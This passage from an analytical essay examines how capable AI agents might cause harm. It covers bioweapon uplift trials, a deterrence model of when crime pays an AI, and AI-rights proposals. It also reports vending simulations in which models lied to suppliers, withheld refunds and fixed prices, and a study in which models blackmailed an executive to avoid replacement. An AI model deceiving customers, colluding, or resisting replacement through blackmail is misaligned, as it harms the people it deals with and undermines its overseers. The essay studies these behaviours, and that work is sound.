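The larger change is that a group with an AI would no longer have to choose between secrecy and expert advice. Aum had to choose because every expert it consulted was a possible informer. An AI that already has the expert's knowledge can advise its own staff. This holds only if nobody is monitoring the AI, and some developers do monitor their models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the developer Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports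 that one of the cases involved a foreign military laboratory. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines would not face this monitoring.

The AI would still need materials, a building, and people who would do the work and keep quiet. Asahara bound his inner circle to him through faith and then through shared crimes, which made it dangerous for anyone to leave. It is unclear whether an AI could win that kind of loyalty by talking, but it might need less of it than one would think. Bleek notes that ordinary members staffed the sect's weapons facilities, often apparently without knowing what the facilities were for. An employer who divides the work into small enough tasks can keep most of the staff from learning its purpose, at least until someone notices a clue such as a strange smell.

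### Can an AI supply the missing skill?

The most direct evidence comes from a trial run in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

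Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' opinion of their assistants fell over the weeks.

The trial can't show that AI gives no help with laboratory work. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI users did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at one basic task, compared with 55% of the others. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helps modestly, and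 a large effect is unlikely for those models and users.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined one task from the same trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 AI users had chosen suitable materials but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that poor lab skills were the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate to 41%. Many of the others had flawed plans before they began the lab work, often after bad advice from the AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well novices would do with a good plan, since people who could recognise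 one may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the new analysis attributes part of the failure to bad advice, which has been getting better with each model, rather than to lack of skill, which AI improves slowly if at all.

In another SecureBio paper, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean two different things. One is manual technique, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision and in weeks without. The other is expert judgement, which takes years to develop and includes working out why an experiment has failed in a way no manual describes. They think the simplest routes to harm require only manual technique.

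Aum's history seems to count against that last claim, since the group had years, money and a trained virologist and still failed with biological weapons. But what it lacked was mostly judgement. If Jia and colleagues are right that people can learn the manual skills quickly, and if AI models are becoming able to supply the judgement, then the barrier that stopped Aum is weaker than the group's history suggests. Some of the barrier remains, because an AI adviser can't touch or smell anything and depends on what a novice thinks to report.

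The trial also differs from the imagined case in ways that could make it understate or overstate the danger. A novice consulting a chatbot has to know what to ask, and 40% of the AI users never showed it a picture. An AI in charge would demand pictures and give the orders. The sect's staff also had training, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do. But Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an outlaw group would have to acquire without attracting attention.

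No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study of 57 novices, which found that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, but on tasks done entirely at a computer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans, with help from either Reflection's new model or the open-weight model Kimi K3. The trial's result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials.

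### What a developer says about its own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of either kind.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Aum, which had a billion dollars and its own scientists, was such an actor. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

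These are a company's judgements of its own products, and outsiders can check them only in part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that the September verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations by people, and identifies no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to the threshold, so verdicts from different months may not measure quite the same thing. The company's actions are easier to check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November the company still blocked most biology research tasks in the public version of its newest model and required organisations to apply for fuller access.

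A new weapon would also need people to do the laboratory work. The Hindustan Times article *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes an experiment in which AI designed whole viruses that infect only bacteria. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute built and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 worked. One of the 16 contained a change that human engineers had tried and failed to make. The AI had contributed something new, but trained people in a good laboratory had to build and test hundreds of designs to find it.

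### More planners, few volunteers

Copying itself would help a malicious AI less here than in fraud, because the copies would still need laboratories, and each additional site gives neighbours, suppliers and police another chance to notice. Copies could instead advise many separate groups. CNAS (2011) quotes the Danzig study's comparison of such groups to the chambers of a revolver, most of them harmless and a few loaded. Aum stayed mostly harmless partly because it had a bad leader and the wrong specialist. If every group had the same competent adviser, more of them would be dangerous.

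Few groups seem to have attempted what Aum did. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how prominent Americans predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, which did not happen. When Bleek wrote, he knew of only two attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons of the kind Aum wanted. Technical difficulty, which AI could reduce, may explain some of this. But few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and an AI that wanted to would have to find those few or hire people who never learned what they were making.

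## A paperclip maker that has to live under the law

Unlike Aum's leaders, who wanted people to die, Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser wants only paperclips. If it is no more capable than a good businessperson, its easiest way to get them may be to earn money and buy wire. Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people could live at peace with many such AIs if the law gave the AIs something to gain from peace.

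Barnett set out the paperclip case two days later, in a comment below the post. He argued that a maximiser of roughly human ability that turned to theft, fraud or violence would risk being imprisoned or switched off, and it can't acquire paperclips while it is off. If the law lets it own property and trade, he said, it will end up with more paperclips by working openly. Whether the agent stays honest depends on how much it could steal, how likely it is to get away with it, and how much it has to lose, but Barnett gave no numbers for these.

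### When crime pays

Let V be the value to the agent of carrying on lawfully, G the gain from a crime, and p the chance that investigators catch the agent, in which case it loses the gain and they shut it down. An agent that obeys the law has V. An agent that commits the crime ends up with V + G with probability 1 − p, and with nothing otherwise. Crime pays when (1 − p)(V + G) is greater than V, which is the same as

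G > V × p/(1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2 and V is $2 million. Then p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so a crime is worth committing only if it yields more than $500,000. If the agent expects its developer to replace it within months, V might be only $50,000, and the threshold falls to $12,500. The same agent would then take a chance to steal $100,000 that it would have turned down in the first case.

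The formula assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. This fits a paperclip maximiser better than a person, because the maximiser values its millionth paperclip as much as its first, while most people would not risk a comfortable life on a fair bet to double their money. So a given risk of capture should deter the maximiser less than it deters us. Real AI systems may not weigh gains and risks this way. Trials in which they ran businesses or faced replacement are better evidence of what they do.

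Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Barnett with an example of a far worse crime. An AI has a contract with people who manage their side badly, and it would double its wealth if a pandemic killed them. It has a 40% chance of getting caught if it releases one. In the formula, G equals V and the threshold is two thirds of V, so the AI can expect to profit from releasing the pandemic. The same is true of any crime that doubles the agent's wealth if the chance of capture is below half.

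Barnett replied that a pandemic would also cause a recession, and that the survivors, who would still control most of the physical world, would retaliate. This is a fair answer to the pandemic example, but it doesn't apply to fraud, which can make one agent rich without disrupting the economy it trades in.

Byrnes also doubted that we can learn much from human behaviour about how often crime is profitable, because most people never consider theft or murder. He suspects that anybody who spent months looking for safe and profitable crimes would find some. If he is right, the average crime matters less than the best one an agent can find. An agent with $2 million to lose could reject thousands of opportunities and wait for one where p is 1%, which would be profitable if it brought in more than about $20,000.

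Barnett thinks people avoid such schemes mainly because the schemes fail. If one worked, others would copy it until society changed its rules, as schools may have to do now that students cheat with ChatGPT. Institutions do adapt, but they can be slow. The SEC received complaints about Madoff for sixteen years without stopping him.

Enforcement also costs money. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc owned by humans. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and the humans then decide whether to pay to punish a theft. The AI likes unpunished theft best and punished theft least, so it trades only if it expects punishment. But humans who weigh the cost won't punish a theft when doing so would cost more than the zinc is worth. An agent that understands this will prefer many small thefts to one large one.

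Even for an AI far stronger than people, Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI, and the AI doesn't care about the long term. A much weaker AI could meet the third condition simply because its developer is about to replace it.

### An agent with nothing to lose

Under present law, an AI system is property. Its owner keeps whatever it earns and may delete it at any time. If the owner doesn't share the AI's goal, V and the threshold are therefore both close to zero, and almost any crime is worth attempting, even one that will probably fail. Barnett's argument does not work for AIs as the law now treats them, which is why he wants the law to change.

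*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the fullest case for changing it. Salib and Goldstein consider AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an open conflict. They argue that threatening such an AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Economists have similarly argued that a criminal who already faces execution has no reason to avoid another crime.

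They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. "Attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently, because a half-hearted attack invites revenge. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

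Giving AIs a right not to be deleted could resolve the dilemma, but Salib and Goldstein show that this solution easily fails. In the model, the right moves some of the winnings to an AI that submits to human control, so that it gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by submitting than by rebelling, which would bring it only 1,000. But if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from rebelling, which leaves them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Such protection is also only a loss to humans, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

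They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They think the right to vote is probably unnecessary. An AI might do medical research in exchange for computing power that it could use for its own goal. Each side receives something it values more than what it gives up, and over many such deals each gains more than it could seize in a single attack. Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce, but a contract not to attack would be useless because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue.

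These rights raise V in the formula. If an agent's expected lawful gains rise from $50,000 to $2 million, it will pass up crimes forty times as large. The state can also fine an agent that owns something, so the state no longer has to choose between shutting the agent down and doing nothing.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor fit for a single agent of human ability, because such an agent can't permanently disable humanity, which is the move that makes the game so dangerous. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, and suggest that this may be realistic if millions of copies share a goal and can coordinate. An agent on its own faces a simpler choice between working and stealing, and there the case for rights doesn't depend on the game's payoffs. Salib and Goldstein also say that rights are "not a panacea".

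Alex Mallen, another commenter on Barnett's post, thought it too risky to free AIs before people can tell whether their goals are safe, because selfish ones could end up with absolute power. He suggested paying them now and promising freedom later. Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to control untrustworthy AIs, similarly preferred to pay AIs while also guarding against them, much as a bank pays its tellers and makes it hard for them to steal.

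Barnett answered that a promise of payment is worth little to somebody with no rights. He asked readers to imagine that aliens had made them in a laboratory and offered a reward for admitting to disloyal goals, but might freeze them for an unknown time after they confessed. Few people would confess. This is a good objection to informal deals, but legal rights don't fully solve the problem, because a parliament that grants rights can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein rely on the gains from trade to keep humans from repealing them. Those gains would have to exceed what an owner gets from an AI that works for nothing, and as long as control methods work well, owners may see no reason to start paying.

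Rights could also make an agent more dangerous. A bank account would give it something to lose, but would also let it hire people and rent computers in its own name. Salib and Goldstein think AIs are less likely to use their rights to gain power than it might seem. Whether they are right depends on how much the agent could gain from crime once it was rich.

### Copies and untraceable crimes

The threat of shutdown is weaker if other copies will carry on making paperclips. If the agent can replace a captured copy for $10,000, then $10,000 takes the place of V in the formula, and with p at 0.2, a crime is worthwhile to the agent if it brings in more than $2,500.

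Now suppose the developer responds to a single crime by withdrawing the whole model. If a hundred copies each had $2 million of lawful gains ahead of them, the loss would be $200 million, and a crime would have to bring in at least $50 million to be worthwhile. Copying can therefore weaken deterrence or greatly strengthen it, depending on whether the authorities shut down one copy or the whole model. If the weights are open, the developer can't withdraw the copies other people hold, so only the weaker deterrent remains.

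Collective punishment reduces a copy's benefit from being honest, because the copy may be shut down for crimes committed by others. If a law-abiding copy has a 10% chance of being shut down and a criminal one has a 20% chance, then with V at $2 million, the threshold falls from $500,000 to $250,000. If both faced the same risk, the threshold would be zero.

Deterrence also fails when investigators know about a crime but can't trace it to a particular agent. If p is one in a thousand, an agent with $2 million to lose gains from any theft above about $2,000. Legal rights help very little here, since even a V of $200 million raises the threshold only to about $200,000. Rights would have to come with a way to trace each act to the model responsible for it, and preferably to the operator as well.

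### Relying on law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky about sudden leaps in ability, was confident in trade before Barnett was. He argued that people worry too much about what AIs will want. In his blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant would look for a place that needs his skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps crime down, and would give little thought to the inhabitants' values. Living among robots of roughly human ability would be like living among fellow citizens in such a place. If the robots were far more capable, it would be more like retiring abroad, because people would have few skills to offer but could live on their savings as long as the robots respected property.

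Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* replies to a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster from a powerful AI with the wrong values. Hanson finds only the usual reasons for fearing foreigners: an inherited fear of strangers, the worry that richer newcomers will outbid us for scarce things such as houses with sea views, and the risk of war and theft. He takes war and theft seriously, but thinks people have reduced both through binding commitments and monitoring each other, with little help from sympathy. He later added that he was not saying there was nothing to fear. He advised having robots and people live mixed together, so that alliances would include both, and using the same institutions to settle disputes among robots as disputes between robots and people.

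Those shared institutions would protect humans once they had become weak. An AI that robs people under a law that also protects other AIs threatens those AIs' property too, which gives them a reason to stop it. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson sees no more reason for robots that became powerful gradually under such a law to exterminate humans than there now is to exterminate retirees. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to him, starts from the harsher premise that a stronger party will take people's property when it is worth more, after subtracting the cost of stealing it, than anything those people could produce with it. Its author nevertheless moved some way towards Hanson's view. If robbing humans damages the law that AIs use among themselves, the cost of stealing includes that damage.

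But foreigners and young taxpayers have consciences, and Byrnes thinks Barnett overlooks how much the law depends on this. The great majority of people care about social norms and will punish offenders even when they lose something by it, so honest police officers, judges and tax inspectors are fairly easy to find. If nearly everybody were a sociopath, the police would need supervisors, and those supervisors would need supervising too.

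Another commenter, aogara, pointed out that companies and states can be ruthless too, and that institutions restrain them tolerably well. Byrnes replied that humans, who need breathable air, still run companies and states. His objection has limited force while people staff the courts and the police, because a few callous agents then face the same majority that psychopaths do. It becomes stronger as AI systems take over enforcement.

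It is also stronger if the agents act together. Human conspirators have to fear informers, but copies that share a goal have no obvious reason to betray each other. Acting together raises G, and it also lowers p if it overwhelms the investigators. Agents have already worked together without permission, in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents fight only when bargaining fails, since some deal would leave both better off than a war. Byrnes answered that when one side can threaten great harm, the deal is extortion, and giving in once invites a larger demand. In his worst case, the AIs together offer humans a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Barnett thought that humans would still be better off overall even if some extortion occurred, because AIs would create so much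 wealth. Shlegeris attributed most of the disagreement to Barnett's forecast that AI abilities will grow gradually and be spread among many AIs, which would make a common plot against humans much less likely.

The formula fails when the agent could gain control over the law itself, because p then depends on the outcome. An agent that controls the police or the legislature has less to fear from every later crime, and nobody can take back what it gains. An attempt that fails nine times out of ten is still worthwhile if G is more than nine times V. For an agent with $2 million to lose, that is $18 million, and control over a country's laws is worth far more. The agent may not need to commit a crime. Byrnes compares the danger to regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who regulate them, and much of that influence is legal.

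One of Hanson's readers made the related objection that a law protecting everyone must include ways to stop power from becoming concentrated, and that these work only if many AIs compete with each other. Barnett hopes that in the long run humans will become harmless to AIs as they lose influence, so AIs will have little reason to attack them. But AIs may still have a reason to attack if humans own things worth taking.

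### When harm is the goal

Hanson wrote that if robots get what they want mainly through trade, people shouldn't much care what the robots want. A malicious agent is an exception, because paying it only makes matters worse. Barnett concedes this, and gives the example of an AI that values theft for its own sake, which he says property rights would not make safe.

The threat of capture still has some effect on a malicious agent, for which V is the harm it expects to do later if it stays free. A patient one will therefore avoid small crimes that could expose it and wait to commit a large one. Fear of a raid delayed Aum's leaders too, but a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to investigate. With an indifferent agent, a high enough V can prevent the crime altogether.

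Barnett believes that only a small fraction of possible agents have inherently destructive goals. That may be true, but people can build such an agent on purpose. Salib and Goldstein mostly leave deliberate misuse aside, but they note that it merges with the problem they study whenever somebody gives a harmful goal to an AI that can plan over the long term.

*Law-Following AI* proposes instead that developers design AI agents to obey human laws from the start. An agent that refuses to break the law whatever the reward doesn't have to be caught or bought off. A reader had already objected to this idea in response to Hanson, arguing that if builders can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other good values as well. Byrnes said much the same to Barnett. The law may still be easier to teach than the whole of human values, because legislatures write it down and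 courts settle what it means. But someone who wants a malicious agent will leave that training out, or try to remove it from a model with open weights.

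## AI agents in business: the vending trials and the blackmail tests

The paperclip maximiser is imaginary, but AI agents have run real and simulated businesses under instructions to make a profit. Andon Labs, a company founded in 2023 that tests AI systems, set up most of these trials. It used ordinary commercial models, which their developers train to be helpful and honest, so none of the agents started out indifferent to people. The trials test how far the agents stay helpful and honest when their goal is profit, and how good they are at achieving that goal.

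### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, keep notes, chat with customers, and email a wholesaler and restockers who charged by the hour. Andon Labs played both roles. In its prompt, Claudius was told to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

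Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. It agreed that this made no sense and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. At the end of March, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

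Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes how the shop's results improved. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model, and the agent gained a web browser, a customer database and a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

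Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic installed a second agent as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this explains why the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Using one copy of a model to supervise another may therefore give an owner little protection.

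The agents also came close to breaking the law out of ignorance. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of a large amount of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The agents dropped each plan when an employee pointed out the problem.

Anthropic's staff were playing around, but other testers went further. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters, who had a machine in their newsroom, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted it. An agent this easy to manipulate is not yet much of a threat to the people it deals with.

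### A shop with human staff

Andon Labs had installed seven machines in company offices, with total sales of more than $14,000, by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Within a year of the first office shop, it had moved on to stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

One of these, Andon Market in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how an agent named Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop and turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed about twenty people by video call with the camera off, registered the shop for rubbish collection and arranged a security system. An AI agent can therefore already hire people and buy services through ordinary channels, provided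 that a company takes on the legal obligations, as Andon Labs did by signing the lease and becoming the workers' legal employer.

The shop had not made a profit by September, and its rent alone is $90,000 a year. Luna was also a lenient manager. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its attendance policy and did nothing until Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy and reconsider the employee's case. Luna then recommended dismissal, which the lab's staff reviewed and carried out. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded this as "no issue".

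### A simulated year of vending

A simulation can be run many times, while a real shop takes months to produce one result. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the original version of Andon Labs' simulation, an agent manages a vending machine and instructs a second program that does the physical work, such as stocking and collecting cash. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version covers a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

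The prompt in the second version tells the agent to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year. A human manager would probably understand that the owner did not mean fraud, but the words do not exclude it. In the Arena, a competitive version in which several agents sell at the same location, unprofitable agents face shutdown, according to a prompt quoted in *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report. Misconduct under such orders is poor evidence that a model wants money for itself, but better evidence of how it would act if somebody gave it an indifferent agent's goal. Any careless or greedy owner could do that in one sentence.

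The agents start with $500. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reached $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents that figure as the result of a contest with two rivals, but TechFeed shows that Opus 5 earned it operating alone. In the contest, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, compared with $7,000 for Opus 5.

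Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn around $63,000, so Opus 5 made less than a fifth of what it could have. That estimate doesn't depend on anyone having played the game, and a typical shopkeeper might do much worse. Still, these agents are well below the moderately superhuman level in business, even though the same models write software very well.

### How the agents treated customers, suppliers and rivals

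Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". According to Claude World, an unofficial site, the model's review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also falsely told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got 40% off. Inc. reports that it also invented lower quotes from other distributors. In the Arena, it organised its rivals into a price cartel.

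Its successor Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by it. It also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that some of the earlier behavior had returned in Claude Fable 5. The model lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten.

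Fable 5 did these things even though it knew the law. In one run it wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could violate American competition law and then proposed price floors anyway.

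The cartels were not very stable. In the contest between Opus 5, Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke eleven such agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. After abandoning one deal with Kimi, Opus 5 said nothing for a week while Kimi kept to the agreed price and lost sales. Opus 5 made no false promises of refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved them and refunded customers only $8.54 in six Arena runs.

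An honest strategy sometimes won these games, and most of the results do not suggest that cheating made the agents rich. Opus 4.8 is an exception, since it behaved better and earned less. Fable 5 cheated and still earned less than the older Opus 4.7, and in the Arena it finished behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. Opus 5 broke the most truces and lost to Sol. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, but Altman runs the company that made GPT-5.5.

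### Blackmail to avoid replacement

A vending business rarely gives an agent a reason to threaten anyone. Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic created such a reason in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of sixteen models from several developers. An agent handles email for a fictional company and has the goal of promoting American industry. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and will wipe it that afternoon and install a replacement with a different goal. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

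The researchers then varied the story to see what caused the threats. Many models still used blackmail when they faced replacement but their goal did not conflict with the company's plans. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict, blackmail almost disappeared, so finding a secret was not usually enough to prompt it. In the earlier deterrence formula, an agent that expects to be deleted within hours has almost nothing to lose.

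Newer models do far better on this test. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in the test. But the scenario has been public since June 2025, and a developer can train a model to behave well in a familiar scenario without changing how it behaves in others. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on this test, but it lied to suppliers and withheld customers' refunds in the vending trials.

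OpenAI ran its newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. These tasks resemble real work more closely than a story about an affair does, but they provide little evidence of how Astra would respond to a threat of replacement.

### Would they do it outside a test?

All of the deliberate misconduct described here took place in simulations, and the models often noticed that they were in one. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model cheats customers because they are simulated, the vending results exaggerate the danger to real customers.

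But recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In one version of the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. This comparison relies on the model's own statements, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they know nobody will suffer.

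Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, also replies that people can tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can do so reliably. An agent that mistook a real shop for a simulation would treat real customers the way Fable 5 treated simulated ones. This mistake seems possible, since Claudius has been wrong about its own situation before, when it believed that it owned a blazer.

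The real shops are the best check on the simulation results, and the agents running them were more lenient. Luna was running on Fable 5, the same model that formed cartels in simulation, when it excused an employee who opened 91 minutes late in July 2026. That was too lenient. Claudius and its manager had also given refunds, which the simulated agents withheld. The real shops differed from the simulations in several ways, so it is hard to say which mattered. Luna's instructions were to turn a profit, with no mention of doing whatever it took. It dealt with actual people, and a monitoring system compared its conduct with its instructions and alerted the lab to violations. An owner with bad intentions could change the instructions and the monitoring in an afternoon.

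Another complaint about the blackmail study is that it gave the agent few other ways to protect its goal. The researchers limited the options deliberately, to find out whether a model would resort to blackmail at all, so the 96% doesn't estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary offices. This complaint applies less to the vending trials, because the agents could always sell drinks at a fair price.

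Developers and outside testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it announced that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Andon Labs reported the broken truces within days. Both may be right, because Anthropic used a standard set of audits, while Andon Labs gave the model rivals and a strong incentive to win. The Andon Labs test is more relevant to an agent in commerce.

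### Small rules first

The agents were fairly consistent about which rules they broke. They lied in negotiations, withheld small refunds and fixed prices, but Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests that the line may depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one test. An agent indifferent to harm would draw the line in the same way. A more innocent explanation is that developers train models to refuse anything that looks like fraud, while the text the models learn from is full of people who bluff suppliers. Andon Labs could test which explanation is right by giving agents the chance to try an easily detected bluff and an untraceable fraud.

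One such agent does little financial damage. If Opus 4.6 kept $300 of its customers' refunds in a year, it did about as much harm as a dishonest shop assistant, which is at the bottom of the first level. A hundred thousand machines doing the same would keep $30 million, taken a few dollars at a time from people who would seldom complain to the police. Card companies would reverse some of the payments, and a regulator that noticed the pattern could order the developer to correct every copy at once. But someone would have to put many complaints together to see the pattern.

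Price-fixing could cost customers more. With a price floor of $2.15 on a drink that costs the seller $1.50, buyers pay up to 65 cents more per bottle than they would if a price war drove the price down to cost. For a machine that sells 30 bottles a day, this comes to about $7,000 a year. The agents' cheating of each other was most of what protected the simulated customers, since agents from three competing developers had little reason to keep their word. Customers would lose that protection if one company ran all the machines on a street, or if copies of one model settled on the same high price without exchanging a message that a regulator could find.

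## An AI that changes minds and raises money: the persuasion trials

The vending agents earned their money by selling drinks. An agent that wanted votes, donations or accomplices would have to persuade people, since it has no body and cannot vote. People who worry about this often treat three claims as one: that AI persuades better than an expert in a single conversation, that it can hold millions of conversations at once, and that it can talk anyone into anything. The evidence for some of these claims is much stronger than for others.

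### AI against debate champions

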